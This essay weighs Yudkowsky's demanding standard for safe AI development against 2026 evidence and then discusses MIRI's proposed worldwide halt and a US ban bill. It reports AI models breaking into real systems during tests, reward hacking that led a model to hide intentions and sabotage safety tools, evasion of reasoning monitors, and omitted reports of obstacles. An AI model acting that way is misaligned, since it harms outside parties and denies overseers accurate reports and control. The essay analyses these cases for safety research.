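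The critic's best evidence is the large effect of clear statements. Opus 4.7 stopped attacking the real company entirely when a note from its operator prohibited access. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access. This takes no extra work and would probably have prevented some of the harm. But it works because existing models usually follow clear instructions, and the dispute is about models that might not.

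### Signs that training pulls the wrong way

A method is more likely to keep working if further training makes a model better behaved, or at least no worse. Højmark and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it followed. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

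A defender of the high bar would expect this, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader scores highly. A model that has learned to seek high scores will behave well only where the grader's criteria match what its developers want. A critic would stress that the run shows what happens without safety training, which companies normally include. Anthropic has some evidence that alignment training can substantially reduce this kind of behavior. Højmark and colleagues also gave developers a way to measure the tendency early, which defenders of the high bar sometimes think is impossible.

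OpenAI's results from November 2026 are mixed. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company reported that its new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding product greatly reduced these omissions.

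In the document it published with the models, OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model misbehaves less and recognizes tests more, its makers can't easily tell how much of the improvement is real. Still, the more capable model's score was roughly flat, which is not what we would expect if alignment were getting much worse with each release.

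### What anyone predicted

There were warning signs before the 2026 break-ins. In November 2025 Anthropic published a paper on what happens when a model learns to cheat on its training tasks. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that an experimental model trained on real coding tasks began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to.

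In August 2026 Anthropic ran a stronger version of the experiment. It trained a model on 80 real training tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. It then put the model in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. The model attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models that Anthropic tested attacked in any run.

Before the break-ins, researchers published evidence for their theory that cheating in training leads to worse behavior, but they did not predict the break-ins themselves. Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting signs of whether it was simulated or real. It suspects that cheating during training contributed to Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it did not find a single cause. A forecast that specific conditions would produce severe harm in most runs would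 have been far more impressive.

It would also have required someone to question the assumption that the test environment had no internet connection. Anthropic admits that it relied largely on one layer of defense, the environment's configuration. Yudkowsky uses "security mindset" to mean looking for such assumptions. The incident therefore supports his view that this skill is valuable, though a competent engineer with a checklist might have found this particular mistake.

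Neither side in the wider debate predicted the details. Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their 2025 book that training an AI to succeed also trains it to want things, and the models did persist for 10 to 34 hours despite repeated obstacles. But Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task, tried to evade oversight or coordinated with other agents. People often make excuses like "it's only a simulation", so Barnett and colleagues could say that this behavior fits their theory of human drives.

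In *More Was Possible*, her review of the book, Collier complains that its thesis is "selectively permeable to evidence". In 2006, Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write AIs by hand. Companies now train them instead, but his conclusion is much the same. He also once predicted that AIs would spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and those of Einstein, but they have spent years there. Like Yudkowsky, Collier doesn't expect techniques that worked on a small model from 2023 to scale to much more capable systems, so she wouldn't be surprised if some of them failed.

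The book also tells a story about an AI called Sable that takes over the world. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) found it implausible that Sable's makers would do no real safety testing. Real AI companies did test their models, although their tests missed a lot. That counts slightly against the story, but Yudkowsky and Soares offered it as an illustration.

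### Whether developers stop when they said they would

A company that missed some failures could still be safe enough if it reliably stopped when it found one. Several companies have published rules for when they will hold back a model or add protections. Anthropic's 2023 policy went furthest, committing the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

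Anthropic has followed some of its rules when doing so was inconvenient. Zvi's *Claude 4 You* quotes the company's May 2025 announcement that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, known as ASL-3, as a precaution. These made the model harder to steal and harder to use for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic added them without waiting for proof that the model needed them. But it still released the model, so this did not test whether it would stop.

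The slowdowns of 2026 were more disruptive. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month because it was producing tasks faster than it could check them, and it flagged problems in more than 10% of them. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features. After the break-ins it paused its hacking tests, and it paused its riskier training tasks on unreleased models for several weeks.

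These are real sacrifices for a company with close rivals, but Anthropic chose when to start, what to pause and when to resume. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had each slowed or paused some training and releases, and that "neither is stopping".

OpenAI and Anthropic have weakened their safety promises. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own, *Time* reported. Its leaders argued that the world would not be safer if one careful company stopped while the others continued.

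That argument may well be correct, but a company that would lose too much by keeping its promise lacks the lead time that Yudkowsky's standard requires. Anthropic's own explanation for changing the rule supports him on that point. It now says it would like the whole industry to adopt, as soon as possible, a verifiable way of slowing down together.

A critic can reply that rules are only a means to safety, and that a company that watches its models closely and pauses whenever it finds something alarming may be safer than one that follows an outdated rule to the letter. The release of Mythos 5 is a reason to doubt this, because Anthropic chose the version that employees found more usable over the one that had scored slightly better on alignment. Anthropic says it won't accept such a compromise with more powerful models. Its choice the next time its alignment tests and its customers favor different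 versions will be better evidence than that promise.

### Two views from the same company

People who work closely with much of this evidence still disagree about it. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment work, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) that he considered existing models fairly well aligned. He worried that they had not yet posed the hardest problems, such as supervising an AI whose work people can't check, or training it on long tasks that reward gaining power.

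Jan Leike, who also works on alignment at Anthropic and used to co-lead a similar team at OpenAI, was more hopeful in his January 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable*. Falling rates of misbehavior in automated tests encouraged him, and he hoped to build AIs that could be trusted to do alignment research.

Leike and Hubinger largely agree about existing models but disagree about how much the next ones will resemble them. Both wrote before the summer of 2026, when the kind of testing that had encouraged Leike failed to reveal Mythos 5's problems to Anthropic. That should make people trust falling scores a little less. It doesn't settle whether Hubinger is right about the harder problems, because people could understand Mythos 5's failures once they looked.

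In its own assessment, Anthropic expects current training methods to be able to fix the specific failures in the break-ins, but it calls the robust alignment of extremely powerful models an unsolved problem. Anthropic and its employees Hubinger and Leike all have an interest in the company's success, so outsiders should give more weight to the measurements than to anyone's overall impression.

### What should change somebody's mind

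Defenders of the higher standard should become less confident if developers start to predict their models' failures accurately. Before a release, a company could publish how often it expects the new model to misbehave in specific situations, including some chosen by its critics, and let outsiders run the tests. One accurate forecast would be weak evidence, but accurate forecasts for four or five model generations in a row, through large increases in ability and with the safety methods fixed in advance, would be hard to explain unless the developers understood what they were doing.

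Someone who expects companies to give way under pressure should be impressed if a company held back a finished, profitable model for six months because of a rule it had written a year earlier, while a rival was about to overtake it. It would also be evidence that a lower standard suffices if developers repeatedly found serious failures within days, without a tip from outside, and if their checks caught misaligned models that another team had built to fool them.

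A reasonable critic should become less confident that a lower standard suffices if delays in detecting misbehavior don't get shorter. Anthropic now says that its monitors catch attempts to escape, so if it learns in 2027 that a model spent months breaking into other people's systems, the critic can no longer blame a lack of monitoring. A second bad sign would be a safety method that worked well on several models and then suddenly failed on a stronger one, with good test scores right up to the failure. Mythos 5 came close to this, but a change in its training explains part of the decline.

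The most worrying discovery would be a model that, in ordinary use and without having been trained to, deliberately hid a goal of its own from its developers for a long time. Critics who say that misaligned AIs will keep getting caught would have to explain why this one wasn't. But if developers caught such a model quickly, that would support the critics, because it would give researchers the kind of early failure they have been counting on.

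Neither side could learn from these observations what an AI would do once it could defeat everyone. A defender who had seen five good forecasts could still reasonably want more protection for the sixth model if it was the first with that power. But the defender would no longer have good grounds to say that only a project that meets all six of Yudkowsky's conditions has a real chance.

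## Whether the standard is advice to despair

A claim can be true and still leave people with nothing useful to do. Amber, the investor in MIRI's dialogue about trading drones, faces this problem when Coral refuses to relax her requirement. Coral warns that the person in charge of such a project will probably try "to bargain down reality" by treating the requirement as an expert's opening offer.

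Coral admits that she doesn't know what Amber should do instead. She only rules out launching a better-funded competitor, which would probably end up with another leader like Mr. Topaz and make it harder for a careful company to reach the market first. She also rejects Amber's habit of assuming that bad news is false whenever its truth would leave her little chance of winning, since a few such assumptions are enough to make a plan useless. She thinks people are most likely to find a good plan if they face how bad their situation is.

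This is good advice about what to believe, but it doesn't give Amber a plan. Coral came closer to offering one earlier, when she asked whether the drones carried only a small part of the company's cash and whether anyone checked paper receipts by hand every day. A company that took those precautions could notice a theft, repay its customers and fix the flaw, so it could manage with less talented security staff. Amber's company took neither precaution, and Coral agreed that the world would be better off without it. Someone who can't meet Coral's standard can try to make failures recoverable, or decide not to build the system.

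### Planning for the cases that can be won

Amber's idea resembles how card players plan. A bridge player who can make her contract only if the opponent on her left holds the king will play as if he does, whether or not she believes it. She gives up nothing by doing so, because if he doesn't have the king, she loses whatever she plays. Poker players call the cards that would save them "outs", and *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* applies the term to AI risk.

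This method can fail when the other case is only nearly lost. Suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy, and a company must choose between hurrying and going slowly:

| | Survival if alignment is easy (10%) | Survival if alignment is hard (90%) | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry | 90% | 0% | 9% |
| Go slowly | 80% | 5% | 12.5% |

A company that plans only for the easy case will hurry, because that raises its chance of success in that case from 80% to 90%. But going slowly gives it a better chance overall, and more than a third of that chance comes from the case that looked hopeless. If going slowly had no chance of working in that case, instead of a 5% chance, hurrying would be the right choice.

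Planning for winnable cases is therefore rational if the planner keeps using honest probabilities and the plan does little damage in the other cases. Writing down the assumptions behind a safety plan passes this test, since it helps if alignment is moderately hard and does no harm if it is nearly impossible. Racing ahead on the grounds that everyone will die anyway unless alignment is easy fails, because it could ruin someone else's chance of solving the harder problem.

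### Unmet, unlikely and impossible

People who call Yudkowsky's standard hopeless may mean that nobody has met it, that nobody is likely to, or that nobody can. The difference matters because it makes no sense to tell people they ought to do something impossible, a principle philosophers summarize as "ought implies can".

The philosopher David Estlund, in *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020), thinks people often misuse the principle. They see that no society is ever likely to meet a theory's standard of justice, infer that no society can, and reject the theory. He replies that he could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture, though he never will, so the fact that someone won't do something doesn't show that they can't.

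In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), Estlund proposes that a person can do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. By this test, nobody is able to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck, although anyone might happen to do it. But a man who is too selfish to bring himself to take out his trash is still able to take it out, so his selfishness doesn't excuse him, and it wouldn't excuse him even if everyone else were equally selfish. The philosopher David Wiens has challenged this part of the argument, and Estlund defended it in *Reply to Wiens* (2015).

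Yudkowsky's six conditions seem to differ under this test. A rich AI company could move its servers into a guarded room with no outside connection if it tried and didn't give up, so its failure to do so resembles a person's failure to do the chicken dance. Finding a technical lead with deep security mindset may be more like drawing the jack of hearts. A company might get lucky, but persistence won't help much if its founders can't recognize the right person.

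However, it may be possible to meet that condition eventually. A commenter on MIRI's dialogue described a medical equipment company that decided to take security seriously. It sent a loyal employee to training courses and hackers' conferences, and let him hire consultants. After some years he could judge the consultants' work and recruit real experts. At another company the commenter knew, the security staff got tired of having no influence and quit. These are only anecdotes about ordinary security, a field that already had experts to learn from, but the first company did learn to recognize a skill it had lacked.

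Every company could hire guards, but at most one can have a two-year lead over all the others. A company that can't get that far ahead will have the time it needs only if its rivals agree to wait or someone makes them.

The comparison with Estlund is limited because he is writing about justice, while Yudkowsky is making a claim about cause and effect. Estlund says that he isn't defending practical proposals, and he calls an institutional proposal worthless if it ignores how people will behave. But a claim about cause and effect can be true even if nobody can act on it. Someone who falls out of an airplane needs a parachute whether or not there was one on board. So even a proof that no company can meet the six conditions would show only that nobody has a duty to meet them, not that a company can safely do without them.

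Companies might still have a duty not to start an AGI project. Estlund discusses a professor who ought to accept a book review and write it, but who won't write it if he accepts. Arguably he should decline, because accepting would only make things worse. Similarly, a company that won't run an AGI project safely should arguably not run one at all. Any company can follow that instruction, including one that can't meet the standard.

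### What the pessimists advise

Yudkowsky's best-known advice sounds like despair. On 1 April 2022, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". Kraus describes the announcement as ostensibly an April Fool's Day joke.

But he also told people to keep working. He proposed measuring dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so that a project earns a point for doubling a tiny chance even if that chance rounds to 0% before and after. He said that accepting death and giving up the fight would hardly improve the odds. He told people not to lie about the situation or try desperate, unethical schemes. He expected any lucky break to help those who had kept thinking clearly and had prepared to use it.

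He admitted that he was trying a little less hard himself. He had worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, partly because extra effort makes the most difference at those odds, and he had burned himself out to some degree. A reader who also tried less hard would be following his example, though not quite his advice. The essay about playing to one's outs calls his framing "demotivating and depressing", but another reader said the post had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment.

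MIRI's actual strategy had changed by the following year. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it would be a mistake to give up or to start "piling on optimistic assumptions". MIRI would continue some research but put more effort into persuading governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than people.

Until recently, MIRI had considered such an agreement less promising than a technical solution, because it would be difficult to negotiate and enforce. It changed its mind because its staff had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, for example, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. If governments would not agree to a halt yet, MIRI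 wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later.

Yudkowsky and Soares gave similar advice in their 2025 book, which calls for an international treaty to stop all research that could lead to superintelligence. The sociologist Charles Perrow likewise wanted society to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power. But MIRI does not want to give up superintelligence forever. Bourgon wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed it.

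This is a reasonable reply to the charge of despair. The researcher who asked Yudkowsky in 2017 which AGI project to join could now get a usable answer, which is to join none and help bring about a halt. But Bourgon also wrote that such efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", and that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. A commenter predicted that MIRI would fail to influence politics but would discourage people from doing technical research. If that happened, the advice would do the damage that critics fear from despair, even though it is advice to act.

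### What a halt would require

An enforced worldwide halt would also be unprecedented, so critics can fairly ask why MIRI dismisses one thing nobody has ever done and recommends another.

MIRI's most detailed answer is the draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run using more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The ban would prevent anyone from training another model as large as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models. Owners would have to keep any group of more than sixteen advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored building.

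The agreement would also restrict research, because better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this amount falls to a third every year. At that rate, if sixteen chips were a safe limit today, the equivalent limit would be about five chips in a year and less than one in three years. Without restrictions on research, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers.

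The two courses make very different demands:

| | A project that meets Yudkowsky's standard | An enforced worldwide halt |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | One project, with every rival at least two years behind | The American and Chinese governments, then nearly all the others |
| What is hardest to find | Someone who can spot a fatal flaw that no survivable test reveals | Leaders willing to give up a very profitable technology |
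| What outsiders can check | Guards and servers, but hardly alignment mindset | Large data centers, but hardly research |
| How long it must last | At least a year of dangerous work | Possibly decades |
| Closest precedent | Naval Reactors | Nuclear arms control |

The main advantage of a halt is that it doesn't require anyone to do something they don't know how to do. A government that kept trying to close a large data center would usually succeed. The supply of chips is also easy to watch. In a talk about the plan, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) guessed that only about three factories make the essential part of all advanced AI chips. He was less confident about small data centers, and he called the ban on research one of the plan's weak points.

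The main disadvantage is that so many governments have to cooperate. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did.

Estlund describes a similar case, in which a patient will die unless one surgeon cuts him open and another stitches him up, but both surgeons are going golfing no matter what the other does. Neither should do his part alone, since cutting without stitching would make the death agonizing. The patient still seems to have been wronged, though it is hard to say by which surgeon. Estlund concludes that the two together can be under a requirement that isn't a duty of either one.

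AI companies often make a similar argument, that one careful company would do no good by stopping while the others continued. Even if this is true, it doesn't excuse them as a group. Unlike a surgeon in the middle of an operation, a company or government can promise to stop if the others do, and a treaty with inspections would make that promise believable.

### How good the precedents are

Scher compares the halt to treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He claims only that governments have done similar things "to some extent", not that a halt would be normal. He also lists important differences. Private companies develop most AI, the same improvements make it more useful and more dangerous, and many people don't yet see it as a threat. Far more money is also at stake. He put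 the market for the ozone-destroying chemicals at about $10 billion, and the value of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, at $4 trillion. The AI industry is clearly much larger, although a company's stock market value isn't comparable to a market's sales.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the nuclear precedent in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of their book's online supplement. They say humanity has done "a pretty good job" of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons for eighty years. But nine countries now have them, including North Korea, which built its bombs in defiance of international law. If the book's title is right, one violation of a ban on superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone. The halt they propose therefore has to meet a standard as demanding as the one they think AI projects will fail.

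Yudkowsky and Soares reply that North Korea has never used its bombs, because its leaders know they would not survive a nuclear war. If governments understood that superintelligence would kill them too, they would have no reason to build it. This would require persuading nearly every government of something many experts don't believe. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a country might take the gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They support using force against such a country if necessary, and they point out that the United States bombed Iran in June 2025 to disrupt its nuclear program. Bombing the data centers of a country with nuclear weapons would be much more dangerous.

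Yudkowsky has said he is skeptical of political outcomes better than any in history. A lasting worldwide halt would be such an outcome, so by his own reasoning people should expect it to fail. MIRI mostly accepts this. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their proposed agreement doesn't exist and that the agreement would take "unprecedented international cooperation". MIRI can't consistently treat the lack of precedent as fatal to a careful AI project but unimportant for a treaty. However, its case for a halt requires only that a halt be more likely to work than the alternatives.

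If Karnofsky is right that even a messy effort has a real chance of success, a company may do more good by improving its safeguards than by campaigning for a treaty. Kraus thinks measures less drastic than the treaty could be valuable, particularly if superintelligence is relatively easy to align. Improving safeguards would still do some good if the campaign for a halt failed, and many of the same people could support both.

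Skeptics of a treaty can also be overconfident. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say?* argues that it is premature to say China or the United States will never agree, because nobody knows which terms they would refuse. Either government might accept a clause it dislikes in return for concessions elsewhere. As with Estlund's theory of justice, people who say governments won't agree have not shown that governments can't. But a treaty is a practical proposal, so its supporters need some reason to think governments might agree.

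### What the time would be for

Even a successful halt might not be enough. In *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, Bensinger doubted that even twenty extra years would prevent a catastrophe, because somebody would still have to align a superintelligence afterwards. He also thought a panicked ban could make matters worse in some cases. Yudkowsky and Soares are more hopeful about a much longer delay, and say eighty years "might well be enough".

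Both views could be right. If researchers had an independent 10% chance of solving alignment in each decade, their chance would be 19% after twenty years and 57% after eighty. The real chance per decade might be much higher or lower. Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize, who think people learn to control AI by building and correcting it, would presumably expect slower progress during a halt, when nobody could build stronger systems to study. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people will use the time to make themselves smarter and then solve alignment. One method they suggest, running copies of human minds on computers, would require another technology that doesn't exist.

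Scher and colleagues suggest ending the halt only after alignment researchers have built a record of success over many years and agree on which methods work. A single, globally monitored project might then develop superintelligence cautiously. It would have no legal rivals, so it would need a much smaller lead, but it would still need trustworthy leaders, tight security and people able to find hidden flaws. A halt would therefore postpone the need to meet much of Yudkowsky's standard and give people more time to learn how.

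### A proposed ban in Congress

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to make superintelligence illegal in the United States. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Violators could go to prison for up to twenty years, about the same as for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The bill had not become law by early December.

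Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill. He also reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress controlled by Republicans, who had struggled to agree on much weaker rules, and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight.

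The bill's definition of superintelligence covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. A low threshold makes sense to people who don't know where the danger begins. Scher compares AI development to driving toward a cliff in fog, where the safe choice is to brake early. But a law that threatens products people already use will meet much more resistance than one limited to future systems.

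The bill would make it US policy to seek agreements against superintelligence with other countries, but its ban would apply only to people and companies under American law. If Scher and colleagues are right about how soon a Chinese company would catch up, the ban would delay superintelligence by about six months unless other governments joined. In November, Casar called for the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. That ban would not affect most existing products, so it may be more likely to pass.
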